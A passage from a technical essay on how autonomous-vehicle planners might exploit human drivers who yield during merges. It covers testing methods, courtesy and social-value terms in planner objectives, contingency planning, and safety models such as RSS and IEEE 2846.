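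Once analysts have found the merges, they can compare how hard followers brake behind the ego vehicle and behind human drivers:

1. Find every merge with a follower in the new lane.
2. Measure the follower's strongest braking over the next few seconds, and subtract any braking that had begun before the merging car showed its intention.
3. Match each of the ego vehicle's merges with human merges made in similar circumstances.
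4. Compare the hardest braking as well as the average, since a few dangerous merges can disappear among many gentle ones.

This test most easily goes wrong at the matching step. Suppose the ego vehicle merges into 10 m gaps while most human drivers wait for 30 m. If analysts match merges by gap length, they compare the ego vehicle only with the pushiest humans, and the difference disappears. They should match on conditions that the merging driver did not choose, such as traffic density, the speed of the new lane and the distance before the old lane ends.

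*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* is a partial model for such tests. It used eight criteria to detect lane changes in 25,906 recorded scenarios and repeated its comparison at similar speeds. But it measured the gaps that people leave when they cut in front of a Waymo car, so a test for exploitation would have to measure the gaps that an autonomous car leaves when it cuts in. Chung and colleagues' study of lane changes already looks at the merging and affected vehicles together.

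Measurement error is a further problem. Those scenarios record positions ten times a second, so if an analyst calculates acceleration from three successive positions, a 1 cm error in one of them changes the result by 1–2 m/s². Smoothing reduces the error but can also make brief, hard braking look gentler than it was.

Data on human driving can also show whether a given amount of braking is unusual. Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recordings and rated each possible cut-in by the braking it would require from the vehicle behind. They rated a cut-in as medium risk if only between 1% and 10% of human drivers had braked that hard, and high risk if fewer than 1% had. They wanted to test how an automated vehicle copes when another vehicle cuts in front of it, but the same scale would work for rating the cut-ins that an automated vehicle makes in front of others.

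### What companies and regulators measure

Waymo's published figures and US regulators' reports count crashes. Liu and colleagues argue that the NCAP and IIHS ratings and the main technical standards also miss how a vehicle behaves in traffic, because they concentrate on safety features and malfunctions. Their own tests at the University of Michigan, meant as a model for independent assessment, sort the vehicle's conduct into five levels, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 tests, mostly by being overcautious. But in one test that it passed, where a car in the next lane strayed into its path, it was aggressive in 51% of cases before the other car crossed over, which a pass-or-fail result alone would not have shown.

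Some research benchmarks now score a vehicle's effect on other road users. *OVPD* (2026), a dataset from a driving competition, gives up to 10 points for the ego vehicle's effect on traffic within 30 m and deducts a point for each broken rule, including each failure to yield. It acknowledges that the traffic scenario can also influence the traffic-effect score. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) proposes judging a vehicle by how often it violates others' right of way. Counting violations shows how often a vehicle fails to respect priority, but it gives the same weight to a merge that makes another driver tap the brakes as to one that nearly causes a crash.

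Dong, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Ego2Flow*, measure delay and hard braking across all the traffic in a simulated district. The average delay per trip is

delay = average of ∫ (1 − α) dt,

where α is a vehicle's speed divided by its speed on a clear road, with a maximum of 1. A car that spends a minute at half its clear-road speed loses 30 seconds. Vehicles still waiting to enter the road also accumulate delay, so a policy cannot improve its result by keeping others out. Hard braking means slowing by more than 3 m/s² for at least 0.3 s, so the follower in the forced merge would count and the follower in the gentler one need not.

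LEAD, the best of the three end-to-end systems, had done well on a benchmark that scores the ego vehicle alone. In this test it scored 54 out of 100, while a simple controller based on the IDM scored 72. If the rates were steady across runs, their hard-braking scores correspond to about six events per vehicle-kilometre for LEAD and one for the simple controller. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the simple controller received exact positions from the simulator while LEAD relied on sensors. Dong and colleagues also count braking by every vehicle, including those the tested policy controls, so the total doesn't show whether LEAD forced others to brake or braked clumsily itself.

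### Telling exploitation from competent assertiveness

Skilled drivers also make plans that depend on someone yielding. This differs from exploitation in how the driver responds to the other person, which a tester can examine in two ways.

**Backing off.** Suppose the ego vehicle starts drifting towards the lane line 3 seconds before it enters the new lane, when the follower is 34 m behind. The tester runs the scene twice, once with a willing follower and once with an unwilling one. Both behave identically for the first second. The willing follower then brakes gently at 1.5 m/s², while the unwilling one holds 25 m/s.

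| | Willing follower | Unwilling follower |
|---|---:|---:|
| Speed 1 s before the ego vehicle enters | 23.5 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed as it enters | 22 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Gap as it enters | 13 m | 10 m |
| Braking then needed to avoid contact | 1.0 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² |

With a second to go, good sensors can already detect the difference in speed. A competently assertive vehicle merges in front of the follower that yields and returns to its lane when the other follower keeps coming. A vehicle that enters the lane both times is not responding to the follower. The tester should also delay the refusal in small steps to find the latest moment when the vehicle will still abandon the merge.

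A vehicle that backs off when other drivers don't yield can still exploit those who do. It could accelerate towards every gap, retreat if the other driver keeps going, and take the gap if the other driver gives way.

The tester needs to know whether the vehicle takes more advantage of people who yield more readily. This requires distinguishing drivers who offer a gap from those who give in under pressure.

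| Simulated follower | Before the ego vehicle enters the lane | If it enters | Considerate policy | Exploitative policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a gap | Slows early | Keeps the gap open | Merges | Merges |
| Refuses | Speeds up | Brakes late | Waits | Waits |
| Gives in | Holds speed | Brakes at once | Waits | Merges |

Only the last follower distinguishes the two policies. The exploitative policy needs some sign that this driver will yield, such as a long following distance or a habit of braking early, so the tester must include such signs in the simulation. Even a considerate vehicle has reason to merge where the following distance is long, because merging there is safer. The tester should therefore compare how much braking and delay each driver experiences, not how often the vehicle merges. The planner in the earlier invented example would fail this test, because it pushed more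 than twice as hard when the driver cared more about keeping a safe gap.

Both tests are needed, because a vehicle that cuts in front of careful and bold drivers equally passes the test that compares the two groups but fails the backing-off test.

### False alarms and unrealistic test drivers

Several of these tests will flag ordinary driving. When a road narrows and two lanes take turns merging, almost every merge would end in a collision if nobody yielded. Someone has to check who had priority and what custom allowed before calling such a merge exploitative.

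Even a good detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections when forced merges are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 merges are forced. If the detector flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces 18 correct detections and 49 false alarms, so nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong. That error rate is acceptable for choosing scenes to review but not for publishing a company's rate of forced merges.

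Simulated road users also make mistakes, so a tester could easily judge a policy reckless because of collisions that the simulated drivers caused. *AutoWorld* (2026) tested two traffic models around an ego vehicle controlled by a separate planner. The ego vehicle's collision rate with simulated road users was 10–13% with the better model and 35–38% with the other. Running a cautious planner through the same scenes gives some idea of how many collisions the traffic causes.

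Simulated people can also be too well behaved. The pedestrians in *AETHER* see only the ego vehicle's current movement, after a reaction delay, so they cannot respond to plans it has not yet carried out. When the ego vehicle yielded, they stepped out earlier in 92% of cases. But the recordings contained few examples of vehicles yielding, so Li and colleagues had to assume how strongly yielding encourages a person to cross. They also say that nobody has tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. A test of yielding is least reliable where it depends on an assumed effect like this, so testers should repeat it with several plausible values for that effect.

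### Refusing to yield on public roads

The most realistic test would be to drive in front of or behind autonomous vehicles and refuse to give way. At motorway speed this would be hard to justify, because neither the vehicle's passengers nor the driver behind the tester, who may be looking at a phone, have agreed to take part. Having priority would not justify holding speed either, since a British driver should still drop back when a car pulls into the gap ahead, and a tester who didn't would create the danger the test was meant to detect.

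Low-speed tests by people who have priority and can step back are easier to defend. The columnist who put one foot on a San Francisco crossing and waited did little more than any pedestrian does. But a car that brakes suddenly for a tester may be hit from behind.

Closed tracks avoid most of these problems. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla and an Autoware-equipped Lincoln at Michigan's track, but ran only enough tests to show that the method was practical. The Tesla passed both of its tests, one involving another vehicle and the other a pedestrian or cyclist.

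A company with a large fleet has less reason to stage refusals to yield. If its vehicles attempt 100,000 tight merges a day and 1% of followers don't brake in time, its logs gain about 1,000 such encounters a day. Engineers can rerun these in simulation with a follower that is slower to react or less willing to yield, without putting anyone on the road at further risk. Outside researchers and regulators can do the same only if the company gives them the logs.

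## Counting other people's costs in the planner's objective

Tests can expose a policy that exploits people who yield, but the incentive remains as long as the objective leaves out what those people lose by yielding. Several research groups have therefore added these losses to the objective. In simulations, the resulting cars leave more room, wait more often and cause hard braking less often. How well this works depends on how accurately the software estimates the losses and how much weight someone decides to give them.

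### The courtesy term

Sun and colleagues took the simulated car that cut in front of other drivers and added a courtesy term to its objective:

total cost = own cost + λ × courtesy term,

where

courtesy term = max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost under the baseline).

For each plan, the car predicts how the driver will respond and how the plan will affect their safety, speed, comfort and progress. The weight λ is zero or greater. Because the term never falls below zero, it penalises the car for leaving the driver worse off than the baseline but does not reward it for leaving them better off. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

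The forced merge from earlier shows the effect of the weight. Suppose the ego vehicle can cut in at once or wait 3 s for the follower to pass, and we measure costs in seconds of delay. Cutting in delays the follower by 1.25 s and also causes hard braking and a lost safety gap, which we value at another 4.75 s, so the follower's total cost is 6 s. If the ego vehicle waits, the follower's cost is zero.

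| Weight, λ | Total cost of cutting in | Total cost of waiting | Choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | Cut in |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 3 | Cut in |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | Wait |

The simulated cars behaved similarly. In a lane change with both cars starting at the full-scale equivalent of 8.5 m/s, as the weight rose, the car left a larger gap and the other driver braked less, until the other driver could keep a steady speed. When both cars started at 9 m/s, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind. At a junction, it waited in the middle for an oncoming driver to pass before turning left.

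Sun and colleagues tried three baselines: the car is absent, the car does whatever helps the driver most, or the car carries on as before. All three gave the same result in the lane change and the left turn, because the driver would have kept their speed under every baseline. The results differed when a driver wanted to turn right and the car was approaching from the left. Under the third baseline, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the car made the driver no worse off by going first, and it did. Under the other two, it slowed and let the driver turn.

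The cut-off at zero changes the car's choice because it removes any reward for letting the driver go when the baseline already has them waiting. Subtracting a baseline alone would not affect the choice, because it lowers the cost of every plan by the same amount. The carry-on baseline is reasonable for a car that has priority, but it also favours a car that is already behaving badly. If a car is speeding towards a crossing, for example, the pedestrian's wait counts as normal.

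In another scenario, an obstacle blocked the car's lane, so it had to pass using the oncoming lane. The courteous car waited for an oncoming driver. When the researchers added a third car behind it and gave the courtesy term a high weight, the courteous car reversed to stop the third car from getting in the driver's way. It did this because its objective included costs to the oncoming driver but not to the third car. Sun and colleagues accept that this behaviour may not be practical on real roads, and that being courteous to many people at once remains an unsolved problem.

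They also looked for courtesy in human driving, using 153 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California. They fitted two cost functions to 100 of these, one with a courtesy term and one without, then compared the paths each function produced with the drivers' actual paths in the other 53. The courteous version matched the drivers more closely and left more room for the driver behind than the selfish version did. This suggests that people leave more space than self-interest requires, although space also protects the person merging, and the selfish version may have modelled that benefit poorly.

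### Social value orientation

Social value orientation (SVO) comes from psychology, where researchers measure it by asking people to divide rewards between themselves and someone else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward.

| Angle | Name | What the driver tries to maximise |
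|---:|---|---|
| −45° | Competitive | Own reward minus the other's |
| 0° | Egoistic | Own reward |
| 45° | Prosocial | The sum of both |
| 90° | Altruistic | The other's reward |

The other person's reward counts tan φ times as much as the car's own, so the ego vehicle in the merge example would switch to waiting when φ reaches about 27°, where tan φ is 0.5. Unlike the courtesy term, this formula has no cut-off, so a positive angle also rewards the car for helping people who have no claim on it.

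Schwarting and colleagues used SVO mainly to predict other drivers. Their software works out how a driver would move at each SVO angle and picks the angle that best matches the driver's actual movements. It then treats the encounter as a game in which all the drivers respond to one another, rather than one leading and the others following. They tested this on 92 recorded motorway merges.

| Prediction method | Error relative to a model without interaction |
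|---|---:|
| Every driver is egoistic | 0.947 |
| Best fixed angle for each driver | 0.821 |
| Angle updated during the encounter | 0.753 |

Merging drivers were also more competitive than other drivers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.002).

However, the angle describes how somebody drives, which may not reflect what they want. In one of the recorded merges, a driver first kept the gap closed and then dropped back, so the estimate moved from egoistic to prosocial. The driver may have been generous, or may have given in because the other car was merging anyway. A planner that estimates everyone else's angle while keeping its own at zero could use the estimates to find people it can push in front of. Schwarting and colleagues aim for socially compliant driving, which means behaving as other drivers expect. They suggest that a car might become more competitive when it merges,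 which would make it more predictable without making it more considerate.

### Training cars to count other people's outcomes

The same formula can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained four autonomous cars to help another vehicle merge onto a busy simulated motorway. The cars shared what they could see but not their plans. The reward combined the cars' own driving performance with that of other vehicles, plus a large bonus if the merge succeeded. In one run, a car learned to slow the traffic behind it and then change lanes to open a gap.

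When all four cars were altruistic, 12.2% of merges failed, compared with 74.4% when only one was. Toghi and colleagues designed the scenario so that no car could make enough room alone, so the comparison is weak evidence about an ordinary merge where one driver can let someone in. All the human drivers were simulated. A vehicle that failed to merge hit a barrier at the end of the slip road, which accounts for most of the crashes.

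The best angle lay between selfishness and complete altruism. A companion paper, *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), illustrates why. A strongly altruistic car waited until the merging vehicle was safely in. A less altruistic one braked briefly to make room, then sped up and passed. The merge succeeded both times, but the longer wait delayed everyone behind to give the merging driver extra safety.

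*RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024) trained the merging car instead. The reward included the interests of the drivers immediately ahead and behind in the new lane, on the assumption that they want the car to choose a large gap, enter near its middle and go at least as fast as the vehicle behind. The table shows results from 100 simulated merges at each angle.

| Result | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
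| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Merges in which someone braked hard | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Merges far from the middle of the gap | 19 | 6 | 36 |
| Average speed when merging, m/s | 21.4 | 24.1 | 24.7 |

At 45°, the time to collision with the vehicle behind exceeded 10 s in at least 97% of merges. The other 3% concern the vehicle behind according to the paper's text, but the vehicle ahead according to its table. In the forced merge, the time to collision with the vehicle behind is 1.25 s. But this time can be long even when a car merges 2 m ahead of another, provided the merging car is not slower, so its position within the gap matters too.

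The selfish car mostly caused trouble by moving in front of faster vehicles. The altruistic car often merged too close to the vehicle ahead, and in four of its seven hard-braking cases it was the car that braked. Poots's results support a middle setting, although the difference between two and seven hard-braking cases could be due to chance. The reward directly encouraged central positions and suitable speeds, so improvement on those measures is less surprising than the reduction in hard braking.

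### A balanced car among human drivers

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, tested a similar idea with people. A participant and an autonomous car started side by side, and each had to move into the other's lane before the road ended. The car maximised

joint reward = α × own reward + (1 − α) × participant's reward,

where α is a selfishness factor. The team recruited 21 people, kept the 19 with driving licences and recorded 325 trials. Participants saw the road from above and steered with a keyboard.

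| Selfishness factor | Participant failed to change lane | Autonomous car failed to change lane |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

The car and the participants also both changed lanes sooner at 0.6 than at 1. Bansal and colleagues compared those two settings directly and found a significant improvement for the participants (p < 0.05), but they did not report the same test for the car. The failure rates at the two settings differ by only a few trials.

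The car could do better by giving less weight to its own reward, and Bansal and colleagues think prediction explains why. The planner assumed that the participant was also maximising the joint reward. At a factor of 1, it therefore predicted that the participant would act entirely for the car's benefit, and it kept having to change its plan when they didn't. The experiment changed the car's goals and its predictions together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from consideration for the participant.

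At a factor of 0, the car's objective counted only the participants' reward. The car had no reason to prefer either lane and steered back and forth. Participants still rated it the least considerate of all. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people have to see a driver as rational before they see it as considerate.

Both vehicles in this task needed to change lanes and neither had priority, so cooperation could help both. The follower in a forced merge gains nothing by cooperating, and the experiment does not show that a balanced factor would benefit everyone in that situation.

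### Recent planners and the choice of route

Newer work does not always measure how a planner affects other road users. *MPCFormer* (2025) describes a planner for "socially-aware" driving that reached a motorway exit about 9 s sooner on average than either of two other planners, at a speed about 15% higher. These gains are for the ego vehicle, and a car could also achieve them by making others brake. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026) goes beyond simulation with a field test of cooperative driving.

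Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, apply the idea to whole streams of traffic. They model a stretch of motorway where vehicles joining and leaving cross paths, and through traffic can stay in the affected lane or move over. Autonomous cars choose whatever reduces total delay, while human drivers act in their own interest. Increasing the share of autonomous cars makes no difference over some ranges, and delay falls only when the share passes certain thresholds. A likely reason is that when some autonomous cars move over, selfish drivers stay in the original lane because it is now less congested.

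*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) considers the same mix of drivers choosing routes across a road network. Nobody has to brake for a car that picks a different street, but that car can still make the street slower for others. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, measured this in simulations of two towns. Each autonomous car's reward was

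reward = −(own travel time) − β × (travel time added to everyone else).

The researchers found the added time by rerunning the day's traffic without that car. The table gives results for Ingolstadt, Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, 40% of them autonomous. It compares travel times with those before any autonomous cars arrived.

| Social weight, β | Human drivers | Autonomous cars | All vehicles |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
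| 0 | 1.7% slower | 3.7% faster | 0.5% faster |
| 0.1 | 1.1% slower | 3.8% faster | 0.9% faster |
| 0.2 | 1.0% slower | 2.5% faster | 0.4% faster |

A small weight reduced the harm to human drivers without disadvantaging the autonomous cars, whose slight improvement was well within the variation between runs. Larger weights helped human drivers a little more but made the autonomous cars worse off and eventually slowed traffic as a whole.

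That last result is surprising because at β = 1 the reward counts a car's full effect on total travel time, so in theory raising the weight towards 1 should reduce the total. The problem may lie in the training rather than in the principle of counting effects on others, since each car learned separately and a reward that depended on hundreds of other vehicles may have been harder to learn from.

### Estimated costs and chosen weights

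All of these methods depend on knowing what other people lose. Sun and colleagues' simulated car had access to the driver's exact cost function, and Bansal and colleagues assumed that participants had the same objectives as the car. A vehicle on the road has to infer a stranger's costs and can easily leave some out. If the ego vehicle in the merge example counted only the follower's 1.25 s of delay, it would cut in at any weight below 2.4. It would also underestimate the harm to someone unusually frightened by close traffic. Forecasting errors also distort the estimated costs, because a planner that wrongly predicts that the driver behind will slow early and gently will calculate too small a cost.

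Rough estimates are often good enough, though. At a weight of 1, the ego vehicle will wait if its estimate of the follower's loss is above 3, which is half the true figure. When the estimate is uncertain, the planner can use a value from the higher end of the plausible range.

The weight on other people's costs is harder to settle, because no measurement can determine how considerate a car ought to be. Sun and colleagues call it difficult to set. They could learn a value from human drivers but warn that human behaviour may not be the right target. Schwarting and colleagues' finding that merging drivers are competitive is one reason for caution, because a car that copied those drivers would also be competitive in the situation where forced yields occur.

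Bansal and colleagues suggest tailoring the selfishness factor to the passenger, who might want a more assertive car when in a hurry. But that lets the person who benefits from a forced merge decide how much the follower's braking matters. Experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* wanted equal treatment and protection for vulnerable road users, but they also wanted quick trips and no excessive caution, and these aims call for different weights.

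Competition between companies could reduce the weight they give to other people's time. In one of Psarou and colleagues' tests, only a tenth of the autonomous cars counted other people's time, and the researchers chose those whose routes affected traffic most. Those cars were 0.2% slower than before, while the selfish ones were 4.2% faster. When the tenth was chosen at random, the gap was much smaller, with those cars 3.5% faster and the selfish ones 3.8% faster. A company that gives other people more weight than its rivals do may therefore offer its own passengers slower journeys.

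### When the passenger's gain is large enough

A weighted cost discourages harm but does not rule it out. Suppose waiting for the follower would make the ego vehicle miss its exit, delaying it by 300 s instead of 3 s. It would then cut in at any weight below 50. A weight above 50 would prevent this, but it would also make the car wait 50 s to save another driver 1 s.

The earlier example in which a planner chooses how hard to push has the same problem. With a courtesy weight λ, the planner's best push is 2/(1 + 2λ). This shrinks as λ rises, to about 0.1 at λ = 10, but never reaches zero.

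Some trade-offs of this kind are reasonable. Most drivers would ease off the accelerator for a moment so that a stranger could make an exit. The objection is stronger when the other person has to brake hard, because under the formula a large enough benefit to the passenger justifies the braking. The formula also does not account for who had priority, unless the designer builds priority into the baseline by assuming that whoever has it goes first.

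Designers can combine a weight on other drivers' gains and losses with a hard limit. The simulated human drivers in Toghi and colleagues' experiments change lanes by a rule called MOBIL. It multiplies the gains and losses in acceleration of the drivers behind by a politeness factor, then adds them to the driver's own gain. It also forbids any lane change that would make the new follower brake harder than a set amount, however much the driver would gain.

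### When people take advantage of polite cars

A car that gives other people's costs a lot of weight may invite them to push in. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to examine this at pedestrian crossings. Pedestrians today usually let cars go first, even when the pedestrians have priority, because the driver might be drunk or not looking, as Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* explains. An autonomous car doesn't pose those risks, so people can step out whenever it has room to stop. According to UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, the model suggests that this could slow autonomous cars in cities and discourage people from adopting them, but could also encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking.

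The argument applies to any car that reliably avoids hitting people, even one with a selfish objective, because it will brake once somebody is in the road. A courtesy term matters earlier, when a person is still at the kerb and the car could reasonably go first. Removing the term would therefore leave most of the problem in place and make the car less considerate towards people who never tried to take advantage.

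People exploit the car when they step out or cut in without priority because they know it will stop. Pedestrians who no longer give up their turn at a crossing also delay the car, but they are only using the priority they already had.

People have to recognise an autonomous car to take advantage of its caution deliberately. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes Millard-Ball's point that people may not be able to tell autonomous cars from others while both share the road, and may wait to be sure that a car has seen them. This uncertainty protects an ordinary-looking private car more than it protects a taxi with conspicuous roof sensors.

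Experiments outside traffic suggest that the temptation is real. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people cooperate significantly less with an artificial partner than with a human one when they know which they have. Researchers call this "algorithm exploitation", but the study did not find it in every culture. It also cites work in which artificial partners encouraged cooperation over repeated encounters with people who were unsure whether their partner was a machine. These were game-theory experiments, without the risk of being hit that comes with misjudging an autonomous car.

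A courteous car also need not always give way. With a moderate weight on other people's costs, it will still go first when its own cost of waiting is much higher than the other person's. With Sun and colleagues' carry-on baseline, it has no incentive to stop for someone who would have had to wait anyway. It must still brake for a person who steps out regardless, so some people will be able to exploit it. Drivers leave somewhat shorter gaps when cutting in ahead of Waymo cars, which suggests that such exploitation has been modest so far.

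## Limits on what a planner may assume or force

A hard limit, unlike a courtesy term, applies however much the passenger would gain by breaking it. The planner first discards every plan that breaks the limit, then picks the best of the rest. The limit can restrict what the planner assumes about other drivers or what it makes them do.

### Probing with a way out

In contingency planning, the planner works out in advance what the car will do for each way another driver might respond. The car starts with a move that keeps those options open and commits to one only after detecting the response. Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021), in *Contingencies from Observations*, built such a planner that learns from data how road users respond to one another. Earlier planners had either learned how drivers behave or planned contingencies that accounted for the car's influence on other drivers, but not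 both.

A car turning left may have to cross the path of an oncoming car that might not yield. A planner that has to fix its whole path in advance does best to wait outside the junction until the oncoming car has passed. A contingency planner can enter the junction to show that it is trying to turn, then complete the turn if the other driver slows and wait if not.

The team tested several planners in a driving simulator, with 30 runs for each of three manoeuvres. The table counts the runs in which the car finished as quickly as an expert would and had no near-collision.

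| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contingency planner | 28 | 27 | 27 |
| Assumes that others will do what suits its plan | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Ignores its own effect on others | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner in the last row always reached its goal, but slowly, because it waited for the other car every time. The planner in the middle row had a near-collision whenever the other driver refused to yield. The training data came from scripted drivers who either accommodated the car or did not, so the results do not show how well the method works with people who hesitate.

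Rhinehart and colleagues' planner averages over samples of what others might do, so it may miss a rare response. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a stricter rule. At each step the car looks for a "hopeful" plan, one that works if others behave conveniently. It may follow that plan only if, at the next step, it will still have a safe fallback against everything the other road users could do. Otherwise it carries out the fallback it already has. If the car starts in a safe state, it always has a safe path.

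The guarantee holds only if the planner accounts for everything other road users could do. In practice, it accounts only for movements that follow the traffic rules, so it could miss a driver who breaks them.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, distinguishes such branching plans from reactive methods, which switch to a prepared response after the software detects a problem. In a merge, that response may come too late, because the problem may become visible only when the car is already in front of the follower.

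### The merge with a way out

In one version of the merge, the ego vehicle starts drifting towards the lane line 3 s before it enters the new lane. If it needs 1 s to abandon the move, it has to decide 1 s before entry, when a willing follower has already slowed.

The ego vehicle may continue only if it could avoid a collision even if the follower brakes no further. It would do this by accelerating at 2 m/s² once it is in the lane, which requires a gap of at least the closing speed squared divided by twice that acceleration.

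| | Follower who has slowed | Follower who has not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Speed if braking stops now | 23.5 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Gap when the ego vehicle enters | 12.3 m | 10 m |
| Gap needed to escape by accelerating | 10.6 m | 16 m |
| Decision | Merge | Return to lane |

The escape leaves 1.7 m to spare in the first case and needs about 66 m of clear road ahead. In the second case the ego vehicle has no escape, so it must go back. The rule also protects drivers who hold their speed and would brake only once a car was in the way. At the moment of decision, they look the same as drivers who will never brake.

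Contingency planning stops a planner from forcing other road users to yield, but it doesn't stop the planner from pressuring them to. A planner could satisfy this rule, like the backing-off test, while drifting towards every gap and taking those that nervous drivers open.

The result also depends on what the follower might do next. If the follower slows but then accelerates at 1 m/s², the gap on entry is 11.8 m, but the ego vehicle needs 28 m. A designer who accounts for this possibility has to forbid the merge.

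### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to specify such assumptions is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The paper starts from the legal duty to take reasonable care. Nobody could drive if they had to allow for the worst that everyone else might physically do, so drivers make reasonable assumptions, which RSS expresses as numbers.

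It has five basic rules:

1. Keep far enough back not to run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Never move into another lane recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give and you do not take.
4. Take care wherever you cannot see the whole scene.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The first rule becomes a safe distance. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. The driver behind may speed up during their reaction time, then brakes at no less than a set minimum. The distance is safe if the cars still do not touch:

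safe distance = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear driver's reaction time, a is the most they accelerate before reacting, b_min is the least they then brake, and b_max is the most the front car brakes.

In the merge, v_r = 25 m/s and v_f = 17 m/s. With illustrative values of ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 25 + 1 + 91.1 − 18.1 = 99 m. The merge is reckless because the ego vehicle enters 10 m ahead of the follower, far less than the safe distance.

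Once a gap becomes unsafe, the rear driver has the reaction time to respond, then must brake at a rate of at least b_min until the gap is safe again. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proves that a car that always does this on a single-lane road never hits the car in front, provided that the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never rolls backwards. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that such proofs assume that the other vehicles also act responsibly.

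The assumed reaction time and braking rates determine how cautious the car is. With a half-second reaction time and minimum braking of 6 m/s², the safe distance in the merge falls from 99 m to 51 m. If the model puts no limit on the front car's braking, the follower must treat every car ahead as stationary and keep 117 m away. Mobileye's paper argues that regulators should set these values, since they determine what a driver is allowed to assume about others.

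### Obeying RSS while living off others' braking

RSS deliberately permits a car to benefit from other people's braking. Mobileye's paper argues that a car would be over-cautious and block traffic if it changed lanes only where others could carry on undisturbed. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) turns this point into a sixth rule, that a car should not wait forever for a perfect gap. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a line between acceptable assertive driving and unacceptable aggressive driving.

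The merge shows that a planner can stay within this limit and still delay others. Suppose the ego vehicle enters 100 m ahead of the follower and stays at 17 m/s. That gap is safe, but the follower loses 19 s in every minute spent behind the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle then stops in the lane to drop off a passenger, the single-lane model makes the follower responsible for not hitting it. The model covers collisions but not delay, so the safe-distance formula discourages neither action.

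The third rule seems to forbid forced merges, since they take priority that nobody has given. To apply it, a planner needs some way to tell whether another driver gave way or was forced to. A driver who slows before the ego vehicle is committed may have given way freely, while one who brakes after it has entered clearly had no choice. Checking whether the driver slowed before the decision point in contingency planning is therefore a workable test, though it still counts a driver who was pressured into slowing as willing.

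RSS also calculates each car's duties pair by pair. This keeps the computation manageable, and the proof relies on it. If a third driver has to brake because the follower did, the calculation includes that driver only through their own duty to keep a distance from the follower.

A developer could also satisfy RSS by choosing convenient parameter values. If the software assumes that following drivers react quickly and brake hard, short gaps count as safe. The assumptions about the driver behind matter most here, because optimistic ones make a forced merge look acceptable.

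### A standard for reasonable assumptions

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists what a safety model for automated driving must assume about other road users. According to an IEEE overview (2022), the model must assume a maximum acceleration, a maximum reaction time and a minimum rate of braking for a vehicle behind the automated vehicle. The RSS formula uses the same three assumptions about the rear driver.

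The assumptions must cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as technically possible and having a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. If 1% of followers fail to brake in time for a tight merge, as in the earlier testing example, their failure has a measurable rate, so a planner that relies on yielding may not assume it away. Under the standard, models of behaviour at junctions should allow for people who violate right of way or give it up.

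However, a large fleet can measure very rare behaviour, and a car that allowed for all of it would hardly move. IEEE's overview cites pedestrian speeds from an average of 1.5 m/s at one type of crossing to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a runner. Someone standing 3 m from the car's path would reach it in 2 s at 1.5 m/s and in 0.24 s at 12.4 m/s. A car doing 30 mph travels 27 m in 2 s but only 3.2 m in 0.24 s, so a car that allowed for a sprint from everyone on the pavement could not drive down an ordinary street.

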